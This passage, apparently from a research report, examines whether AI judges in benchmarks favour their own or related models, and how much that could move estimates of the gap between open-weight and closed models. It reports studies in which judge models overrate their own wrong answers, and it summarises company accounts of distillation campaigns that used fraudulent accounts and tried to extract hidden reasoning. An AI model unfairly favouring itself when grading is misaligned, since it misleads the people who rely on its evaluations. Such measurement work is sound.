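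In the AlpacaEval match, each judge's verdict was about nine percentage points from the midpoint between them. Suppose a closed model truly wins 70% of its comparisons with an open-weight model, which is a lead of 147 Elo points. A nine-point bonus for the open-weight model would cut the win rate to 61% and the lead to 78 points, roughly half. That is probably close to a worst case, because the students in the experiment learned to follow instructions only from one teacher.

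Li and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that involve closed models. They compared how AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, and LMArena, which uses human votes, rank the 41 models that appear on both. AlpacaEval placed the three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena did, and placed the GPT-4 version that acts as the judge one place higher. This looks like a slightly larger bonus for the student models (Vicuna) than for the teacher (GPT-4). But it rests on four models, and GPT-4 had little room to rise because it was already one of the strongest. The rankings could also differ for reasons unrelated to the student-teacher relationship, such as the mix of questions.

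The other piece of evidence is a set of human-labelled comparisons between GPT-4 and its students, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. Li and colleagues calculate the share of one side's wins that the judge wrongly gave to the other, and subtract the same figure for the opposite mistake. They report an "error bias" of 17.8 and treat it as favouritism towards students. But they define GPT-4 as the target model, and in their formula a positive value means that the mistakes favoured the target. Read literally, the result means the judge favoured GPT-4 over its students, which would widen the gap. As with Wataoka and colleagues' bias score, noisy human labels also inflate this measure for whichever model usually wins. The result is therefore hard to count for either side.

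### Judges and models that make the same mistakes

Distillation might pass on a teacher's errors as well as its style. A judge marking answers without a key will probably mark a wrong answer right if it would have given the same answer itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own.

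Their measure of similarity, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), is based on multiple-choice questions. It captures how often two models choose the same option, including the same wrong option, beyond what one would expect from their accuracy alone:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

If two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly and their choices are independent, they will both pick the right option 25% of the time and the same wrong option about 8% of the time, so they will agree on about 33% of questions. If they actually agree on 60%, their CAPA is 0.4. A CAPA of zero means that the models agree no more than chance would produce, and a value near one means that they are nearly interchangeable. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option,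 not just its top choice.

Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and 39 models, all open-weight, on 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without their answer options. They used the multiple-choice results to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The models also answered the questions in their own words, and the judges marked those answers without seeing the correct ones.

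Judges accepted a larger share of answers from models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 and was statistically significant for all nine judges. Among equally accurate models, a 0.1 increase in CAPA was associated with about 5 more percentage points of accepted answers when Qwen2.5-72B was the judge, and more than 11 when the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

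This could reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. However, in a check where five judges could see the correct answers, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well at answering in their own words, given their multiple-choice scores. Five of the nine judges come from those two families, so the control for accuracy may understate how many answers from related models should have been accepted, and therefore overstate the effect of similarity.

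Goel and colleagues also warn that they found only a correlation. To show that similarity itself raises the marks, someone would have to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable, which they call a challenging open problem.

The study included no closed models, so it is only indirect evidence about the gap. In a separate analysis of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A strong closed judge may therefore share errors with the best open-weight models even if they didn't learn from it. But it probably shares more errors with other closed models at its own level, in which case the bias would widen the gap. The bias would narrow the gap only if an open-weight model resembled the judge more than the competing closed model did, and distillation is the most obvious way that could happen.

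### What current open-weight models owe to closed ones

The size of the effect today therefore depends partly on how much current open-weight models have learned from closed ones. Vicuna's developers disclosed where their data came from, but the evidence for more recent models consists largely of accusations by competitors and the US government.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, three Chinese developers of open-weight models, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, and that other firms had seen some of the same activity.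 It also says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek.

In July 2026 the White House technology official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale for its model Kimi K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected the claim and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Outside researchers said evidence was lacking, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026).

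OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. That report describes an effort to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, the working that users don't normally see, and calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation". OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but, as Johnson notes in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), offered no hard evidence for the link. The earliest activity OpenAI observed was in the first week of July, and researchers were already discussing Kimi K3 by 23 July, so the campaign had little time to influence that model.

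This evidence doesn't establish how much the accused companies' models learned from closed ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest and uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips, but unlike outside researchers, it has direct access to the traffic. Even if it has identified the right companies, it can see what they asked Claude but not how they used the answers. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are more than 400 times the 30,000 answers that each student model in *Preference Leakage* learned from. But in those experiments the bonus depended on the share of the training data that came from the teacher, which can't be calculated from the number of exchanges alone.

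Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, which leading companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a yearslong debate over where fraud ends and standard practice begins. Whether the developer had permission makes no difference to the effect on a judge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could in principle benefit from a GPT judge as much as any model trained on illicitly collected answers.

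The size of any bonus also depends on which skills the accused companies reportedly wanted. According to Anthropic, the campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and using software tools, not on conversation. Software tests can score much of that work without a judge, and improvements there would be real. A judge's bonus would matter more for explanations, advice and essays, whose style a model may pick up as a side effect.

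One of the alleged methods is more directly relevant to judging. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics so that Claude could serve as a reward model, whose scores guide another model's training. A model trained to earn high marks from Claude may do especially well when Claude is the judge, even if it never copies a sentence of Claude's. In the closest experiment in *Preference Leakage*, students learned from their teacher's choices between pairs of answers, and the score was 5.2%. Training against a grader can involve many more rounds of feedback than that experiment did, so the bonus could be larger.

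These accusations make it plausible that some current open-weight models get a bonus from closed judges, but provide no measurement of it. Li and colleagues tested student models they had trained themselves, Goel and colleagues tested only open-weight judges, and Anthropic's announcement does not cover judging. A direct measurement would need to compare human ratings of a current open-weight model's answers with verdicts on the same answers from its suspected teacher and from unrelated judges.

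The HealthBench results from Pombal and colleagues are somewhat more relevant because they cover more recent models, but they don't fit the simple explanation that judges favor related models. GPT-5 overrated Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and underrated gpt-oss-120b, which, like GPT-5, was developed by OpenAI.

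## The case that judges mostly reward better answers

A judge that prefers answers from its own family may do so because they are better. Closed models are generally stronger, so a fair judge should usually prefer their answers. Answering a question well also takes much the same knowledge as marking it, so the strongest closed models may be the best judges too. If they are, replacing them with weaker judges from unrelated families would make the measured gap less accurate. GPT-4's close agreement with human voters on MT-Bench fits this view. Much of the evidence for self-preference lacks an independent measure of quality, so it can't rule out that the favoured answers were better.

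### When only one answer is right

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate deserved from undeserved self-preference. The tasks were 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and a set of programming tasks that software tests can score. Eleven open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families acted as judges. Each compared its own answers with those of seven other models, from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, with the models' names hidden and each pair shown in both orders.

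The analysis relies on questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly, so a judge that picks its own answer is either right or wrong, regardless of style. The deserved share is how often the judge's answer was correct when the judge picked it. The undeserved rate is how often the judge picked its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Both figures below are averaged over the seven opponents.

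| Judge | Deserved share: maths | MMLU | code | Undeserved rate: maths | MMLU | code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 33% | 53% | 33% | 30% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 69% | 77% | 57% | 64% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 89% | 81% | 34% | 73% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97% | 84% | 85% | 86% | 73% | 63% |

Stronger models picked their own answers more often, and those answers were usually better. Stronger models were also better judges. The correlation between a model's accuracy at a task and its accuracy at judging that task was 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for MMLU and 0.90 for code.

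But when the strongest judges were wrong, they usually stuck with their own answer, which Chen, Wei and colleagues read as overconfidence. Qwen2.5 72B did so 86% of the time, but that figure is uncertain because the model made so few mistakes in maths. Its rate was 100% against five of the seven opponents, which suggests only a handful of questions for each, and the average gives every opponent equal weight.

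A high deserved share doesn't prove that a judge is fair, either. A judge that always picked itself would have a deserved share of 95% if its answer was the correct one 95% of the time, as might happen against a very weak opponent. Against GPT-4o, the strongest opponent, Qwen2.5 72B's deserved share fell to 87% in maths, 45% on MMLU and 40% in code. Those lower shares don't prove bias, because a judge facing a stronger model has fewer correct answers of its own to pick. On MMLU, Qwen chose its own wrong answer over GPT-4o's right one only 21% of the time.

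Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a formula that combines the two kinds of error. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, $u$ the chance that it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and $d$ the chance that it picks its own answer when that answer is better. Then

$$\text{bias towards itself} = (1-a)\,u - a\,(1-d).$$

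The first term is unearned credit and the second is merit that the judge failed to recognise. A judge with $u = 0.86$ and an invented $d$ of 0.98 overrates itself by only 2.4 percentage points if its answer is the better one in 95% of comparisons, but by 42 points if the two models are evenly matched. That is an extreme case, since Qwen2.5 72B's undeserved rate in maths was only 53% against GPT-4o. Still, a judge can look fair against weak opponents and be badly biased in a close contest, which matters for the level gap because it compares the best models on each side.

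### Self-preference or a hard question

A judge may pick its own wrong answer only because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, it isn't favouring itself.

In a rerun of four earlier studies, including the one by Chen, Wei and colleagues, this control accounted for 89.6% of the undeserved self-preference. Only about half of the individual results remained statistically significant, but some of the strongest judges kept a sizeable bias. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 43%, a remaining bias of 19 points. That estimate comes from 50 questions, and the corresponding maths estimate from 20.

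The two studies differ on whether reasoning helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 32B's undeserved rate in maths fell from 71% to 56% when it reasoned before giving a verdict. The rate was 35% for a related model trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit with the control in place. Qwen2.5 14B's excess preference for its own wrong maths answers rose from about −3 points to 18 when it reasoned first.

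These results support the view that judges make far fewer errors that favor their own answers than other errors. But those other errors also tend to shrink the measured gap, so even an impartial judge can understate it.

### Comparing a judge with an outside panel

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a panel of AI judges instead. They object to measuring self-preference as the difference between a judge's scores for its own answers and its scores for others', because that difference includes any real difference in quality. Their measure is

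$$\text{bias} = \text{win rate the judge gives itself} - \text{win rate the panel gives it}.$$

The panel was made up of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which came from the same family as the main judges under test. The tasks were general requests from AlpacaEval, translation from German, and questions that test truthfulness.

On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate over those of Llama 3.1 70B. On the same pairs, Llama gave Qwen 50.0% and the panel gave it 54.5%. The panel's result suggests that Qwen underrated its own answers by about two points and Llama overrated its own by four and a half, although comparing only the two models' judgments would suggest that each slightly favoured itself.

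Larger judges were generally less biased. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, overrated itself by 41.7 points, and the 14-billion version by only 2.1. This is compatible with the high undeserved rates of large models in the other study. Chen, Wang and colleagues averaged over all comparisons, including the many that a strong model deserves to win, whereas the undeserved rate covers only those it should lose.

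The panel is an imperfect standard. On 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models, it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. Many of the disagreements cancelled out, so the overall win rates differed by only three points, 66% from the panel and 63% from the humans. That error is still larger than the bias measured for many of the big models. And if all three panel members share a preference with the judge, subtracting their verdict hides it.

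One of the study's comparisons is directly relevant to the gap because it used a closed model to judge its own answers against an open-weight model's. Claude 3.5 Haiku compared its answers with Llama 3.1 70B's, and its verdict changed with the order of the answers in more than 45% of cases. In the remaining cases, it preferred its own answers 96.6% of the time, while the panel preferred them 88.0% of the time. This suggests that Claude's judging widens the measured gap, but verdicts on close calls are the most likely to change with the order, and excluding them can raise a stronger model's win rate even if the judge is fair. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude only that Claude may be biased.

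### A DeepSeek judge with no detectable favouritism

Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, looked for signs that a judge favors models from its own family and found none. They asked ten models to read academic papers and reconstruct each paper's diagram of causes and effects. DeepSeek v3.2 scored the diagrams from 0 to 1. Because DeepSeek R1 was one of the ten models, they also had Gemini 3 Flash score some of the same diagrams as a check.

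The two judges' scores differed by an average of 0.128 for outputs from DeepSeek R1, 0.114 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.122 for QwQ 32B, a Qwen model. Favouritism should have made the DeepSeek figure stand out, but it was only 0.014 above Llama's and 0.006 above QwQ's.

How much favouritism could the study have missed? The difference between the judges had a standard deviation of 0.090. With 292 outputs from R1 and 214 from Llama, and treating the outputs as independent, the standard error of that contrast is

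$$0.090\sqrt{\frac{1}{292}+\frac{1}{214}} \approx 0.008.$$

The standard error for QwQ, with 89 outputs, is about 0.011. A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. Here that is a bonus of roughly 0.023 in the Llama comparison and 0.031 in the QwQ comparison.

Those amounts are small on a scale from 0 to 1 but large compared with the gap. The best closed model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.535 and the best open-weight one, GLM 4.7, scored 0.493, a level gap of 0.042. A bonus half that size could easily have gone unnoticed. The direction of the small difference is also unclear, because the paper contradicts itself about which judge scored higher.

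The judge compared each output with the source text and the published diagram, which left little room for taste. The result is good evidence that DeepSeek doesn't strongly favor models from its own family when it grades against a reference, but it is little evidence of how a GPT judge would grade essays.

### Do these findings carry over to open-ended tasks?

Chen, Wei and colleagues expect their findings to extend to subjective tasks, although they tested only checkable ones. They argue that self-preference comes from how a model works and was trained, whatever the task, and that even a persuasive essay contains facts and logic that a judge can verify. But their main measures leave out every question that both models answered correctly. On those questions the answers differ mainly in presentation, so a judge's bias toward its own model family would matter most there. When two strong models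 are compared on writing or advice, their answers often differ in the same way.

The reruns by Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the findings only partly carry over. Their control explained 99% of the undeserved self-preference in maths, 83% in translation, 79% on AlpacaEval and 68% on the truthfulness questions. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 32B still favoured its own inferior answers by 12 points more than those of other models. AI judges decided which answers were inferior, so these figures are less certain than those for maths.

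Their only closed judges, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, showed the opposite pattern when they compared news summaries. When the summaries were inferior, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to pick its own than those by large open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3. The open-weight summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, since the control only required both to be worse than the same rival summary. Either way, there is no sign that GPT-4 favoured itself over open-weight models on this task.

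The claim that stronger models make better judges also weakens outside maths and code. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models mark individual answers across 21 tasks. Models that answered better generally judged better too. But on individual questions, a model's ability to answer was only weakly linked to its ability to judge once the researchers controlled for whether the answer being judged was correct. Judges tended to approve answers, so they did well on easy questions, where most answers were correct.

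The judges accepted 1 to 7 percentage points too many answers on grade-school maths, but 23 to 36 points too many on MT-Bench's writing tasks. Accepting bad answers this freely would usually narrow the measured gap between open-weight and closed models.

A good general model can also be a poor judge of one particular flaw. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* reports average correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 between models' knowledge and their accuracy in judging whether answers are safe, with many exceptions. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest of seven judges in general ability but came last at noticing omissions, while GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, tied for first. The omission scores were close, so the exact order may be due to chance, but a similar pattern appeared in two sets of test answers.

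*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers the best support from an open-ended task for the view that judges mostly reward better answers. Ten recent models, five of them open-weight, each chose 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a list of 200. The same models then rated the selections from one to seven without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher than others'. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 had the largest difference, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

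Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. That figure excludes Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything similar scores. Including them raised the average to 0.18, but the effect was not significant when the analysis let self-preference vary between judges. The models wrote no text, so their style could not influence the ratings. The experiment therefore suggests that judges can be fair about the substance of creative work, but it didn't test whether they remain fair when they read a finished story.

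The evidence on advice fits this view less well, because in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers about three places higher than the other judges did. The other judges could all be missing the same thing, though. *MindEval* (2025), a benchmark of mental-health support conversations, found that Claude, GPT and Gemini judges generally agreed with one another more than with human raters. The judges may have noticed something that the humans missed, as the paper suggests, but shared preferences would produce the same pattern.

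None of these studies tests judges on open-ended research reports. Saklad and colleagues come closest, but their judge had a published diagram to check against. For general requests, Awuni and colleagues found that a simple measure of family preference mostly reflected answer quality, with a correlation of 0.95. After correcting for quality, they still found some preference in all four open-weight families.

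## The case that the main gap estimates hardly depend on judges

Family preference can distort only comparisons that use a judge. According to the fourth view, the best-known estimates of the gap rest almost entirely on automatic checks, such as software tests and captured flags, so even a large bias in judges would barely change them. The organisations behind the estimates describe how they score most of their benchmarks, so this claim is fairly easy to check. It holds for most estimates of the lag but not for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where judges help decide more than half of the score.

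### The current estimates

Epoch AI's general estimate of the gap changed little between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models three months and about 7 points behind on its Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it reported a gap of four months and 8 points, and 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer estimates of longer lags for two narrower skills. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months at reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, where the best of them was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

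The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the leading US models, roughly level with GPT-5. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released on 16 June, comparable to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in overall capability and to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in cyber. Based on release dates, it lagged by about six months overall and four in cyber. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, estimates the same model's cyber lag at four to seven months. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones rather than open-weight models with closed ones, but the two comparisons are nearly the same for the leading models of 2026.

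*How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag closed ones by roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions.

| Source | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
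| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures the gap in points rather than in time. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 led with a score of 63. Eleven days later, the programmer Simon Willison noted that GLM-5.2 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 53, ten points lower.

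### Which tests use a judge

The estimates differ greatly in how much they rely on judges.

| Estimate | Automatic checks | Reference-based grading | Rubric or pairwise judging | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90% of the weight | 10% | none | not named |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 87.5%, if domains count equally | 12.5% | none | not named |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 15 of 17 benchmarks | 1 | none known; 1 undocumented | varies by benchmark |
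| Epoch AI, general index | most benchmarks | a few | a few | varies by benchmark |
| Artificial Analysis, version 5.0.1 | 40% of the weight | 25% | 35% | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models |

CAISI describes only one of its current benchmarks as model-graded: FrontierScience, a set of short-answer problems from international science olympiads. The others are scored with an answer key, a flag or software tests, although CAISI doesn't explain how it matches answers in two of its three maths competitions. Those answers are short, and the leading models all score above 90% there, so a lenient matcher could change the gap only slightly.

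In the 17-benchmark analysis, the AI-graded test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions with known answers. All the open-weight results that count there come from sources other than the exam's organisers, which is probably a bigger weakness than the grader. FictionLiveBench, a test of understanding long stories, is the one whose grading is undocumented. The analysis also used a closed model, Claude Opus 4.7, to decide which data points to accept, by considering whether some untested model would have reached a given score earlier. The human analysts overruled it several times, always to accept a point it had rejected. Its judgements could in principle bias the lag, but they concerned release dates and missing test results, not the quality of any model's answers.

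The components of Epoch's general index are harder to identify. In June it combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions seven additions around the start of July. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists at least 50, so it isn't exactly the list behind the May estimate. Most are tests with answer keys or programmatic checks, including nearly all of the older ones for which Epoch relies on developers' figures. Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA Verified need a grader to match short answers to a key. FrontierCode uses a rubric alongside software tests, and a creative writing benchmark can't have a key. Every component must have a score between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that report Elo ratings, such as WebDev Arena, which excludes some of the pairwise contests in which taste matters most.

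The Intelligence Index looks quite different. These are its nine components in November 2026:

| Component | Weight | Scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | software tests | none |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | software tests | none |
| CritPt v2 (physics) | 10% | grading server checks numbers, formulas and code | none |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | checks on the final state of simulated apps | none |
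| AA-Omniscience (facts) | 15% | match with a known answer | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | match with a known answer | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | software tests and a rubric | GPT-6 Luna |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | rubric | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | rubric and pairwise choices | models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |

An OpenAI model is the only judge for 45% of the index, and no open-weight model judges any of it.

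### How far a grader could move CAISI's estimate

CAISI treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Its formula comes from item response theory, a method for scoring exams. Each model $i$ has a capability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, much as the Bradley–Terry model does for head-to-head matches. It then converts capability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI estimated GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, so GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

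CAISI gives equal weight to five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. Once the task difficulties are fixed, a model's estimated capability in this kind of fit depends only on its weighted total score. Multiplying each difference in score by its weight therefore shows roughly where the gap comes from:

| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Contribution to the gap, in points |
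|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 20% | 71% | 32% | 7.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 20% | 79% | 46% | 6.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 10% | 78% | 44% | 3.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 10% | 81% | 74% | 0.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 10% | 96% | 90% | 0.6 |
| FrontierScience | 10% | 79% | 74% | 0.5 |
| Three maths competitions | 20% | 98% | 96% | 0.4 |
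| All | 100% | 83% | 63% | 20.0 |

If the grader's errors produced the entire five-point difference on FrontierScience, the true gap would be 19.5 points instead of 20. Since 20 points correspond to 460 on CAISI's scale, half a point corresponds to about 12, well inside the margin of 28 that CAISI gives for DeepSeek's score. Closed models took about eight and a half months to get from GPT-5, which roughly equals DeepSeek, to GPT-5.5. At that pace, closed models gain 12 points on CAISI's scale in about a week.

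Even a much worse grader would barely change the measured gap. The largest error in Fiedler's tests of AI judges was 17.5 percentage points, and an error of that size on FrontierScience would shift the lag by about three weeks. Dropping FrontierScience and measuring science with GPQA-Diamond alone would widen the gap very slightly, to 20.1 points. There is also no obvious sign that the grader favoured closed models. DeepSeek scored two points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience, even though it trailed by 199 points on the overall scale.

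This arithmetic covers only the nine benchmarks that CAISI reported for DeepSeek. The fit behind the eight-month figure used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, because older models had taken older tests. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report lists Humanity's Last Exam and two multiple-choice science tests among the 16. If all five science benchmarks count equally, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierScience each get 4% of the weight. A grader that overrated GPT-5 by five points on Humanity's Last Exam would then make DeepSeek look further behind by only about 5 points on the 400-point scale.

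The hacking score is a more serious concern. It accounts for 7.8 of the 20 points. CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of the challenges and estimated the rest with the same statistical model. No judge was involved, but a modest error in this score would matter more than any plausible error by the FrontierScience grader.

The GLM-5.2 report leaves out the abstract puzzles and has four domains. If the domains still count equally, FrontierScience has a weight of 12.5%. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on it, against 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, each with a margin of about three points. Even if the grader caused the whole difference from Opus, that would amount to 0.6 points of the weighted score.

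### How far judges could move Epoch's index

Epoch's index uses a similar formula, but gives each benchmark $b$ a slope $\alpha_b$ as well as a difficulty $D_b$. A model $m$ with an index value of $C_m$ has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A benchmark's slope describes how sharply it separates models of similar capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. Going from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a much steeper slope. The same scoring error is therefore worth more index points on a benchmark with a gentler slope. Five undeserved percentage points are worth about 2.5 index points on a test like WeirdML, but only about 1 on a test like ARC-AGI.

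Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of a closed model's benchmarks use judges, that each judge gives it five undeserved points, and that all its benchmarks are equally informative in the fit. Its index value would then be 0.2 to 0.5 points too high. That is at most a sixteenth of the 8-point level gap, or about two weeks of progress at closed models' pace from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The effect could be larger for a model with few results. Epoch requires only four scores in the informative middle range, and if one of the four came from a judged benchmark, the same bias would add as much as 0.6 points.

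The statistical uncertainty in the index is much greater than that. In the May data, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6, with an interval of 148.4 to 159.3 that includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2. All recent models share part of this uncertainty, so the ranking is more certain than the interval suggests. Epoch counts a statistical tie as catching up, so wide intervals can shorten the measured lag. This helps explain why an 8-point gap can correspond to a lag of only four months, when closed models took more than eight months to gain 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's stricter rule adds two months to the lag, several times what the judges in this example could add.

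Epoch AI built a separate index for cyber because its general one included almost no cyber tests. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, it added 34 cyber benchmarks, refitted the whole statistical model and then recalculated each AI model's capability from the cyber results alone. Cyber challenges usually end in a captured flag or a working exploit, so this estimate is probably among those that depend least on judges. But the calculation forces every domain to advance at the same overall pace as the general index, so it can't show whether cyber skills are improving faster than others.

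### Where judges do matter

The same five-point bias would have a much larger effect on the Intelligence Index. If judges favoured a closed model over an open-weight one by five points on every rubric and pairwise component, the reported gap would grow by 1.75 points. If they did so on the reference-graded tests too, it would grow by 3 points. A distortion of that size would be a substantial part of the ten-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and the two Chinese models in August, though the comparison is rough because that gap came from an earlier version of the index with different components.

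An estimate based on measured bias is somewhat smaller. In Pombal and colleagues' medical test, using GPT-5 as the judge widened the average gap between other closed models and open-weight ones by about 2.3 points. The same bias across the 35% of the index that uses rubrics or pairwise choices would widen the index gap by 0.8 points. The effect would be smaller for FrontierCode, where software tests decide part of the result.

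AA-Briefcase is the component that leaves the most room for judges' taste, because they compare how well two submissions analyse a business problem and how professional they look. Artificial Analysis converts the resulting Elo rating to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A bias of 100 Elo points adds five percentage points to this component and 0.75 points to the index.

Artificial Analysis draws each verdict from a panel of three judges to reduce bias towards any one model family. The pairwise panel consists of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. This should considerably reduce bias in comparisons among those three companies' models, since a judge from the same family as a submission gives only about a third of the verdicts on it. It does much less to reduce bias in the measured gap between open-weight and closed models. The panel includes a Claude model but no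 DeepSeek model, for example, and using several judges would not remove a preference for closed models' answers that all three share.

A change of graders in August partly tests how much scores depend on the judge. Artificial Analysis had used GPT-4o to grade Humanity's Last Exam, the open-weight Qwen3 235B for a test of reasoning over long documents, and Gemini 3 Flash for AA-Omniscience. It replaced all three with GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen because it agreed closely with human judgement. Most models' scores moved by less than one point, and the same models stayed at the top. The largest change was a 2.7-point rise for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

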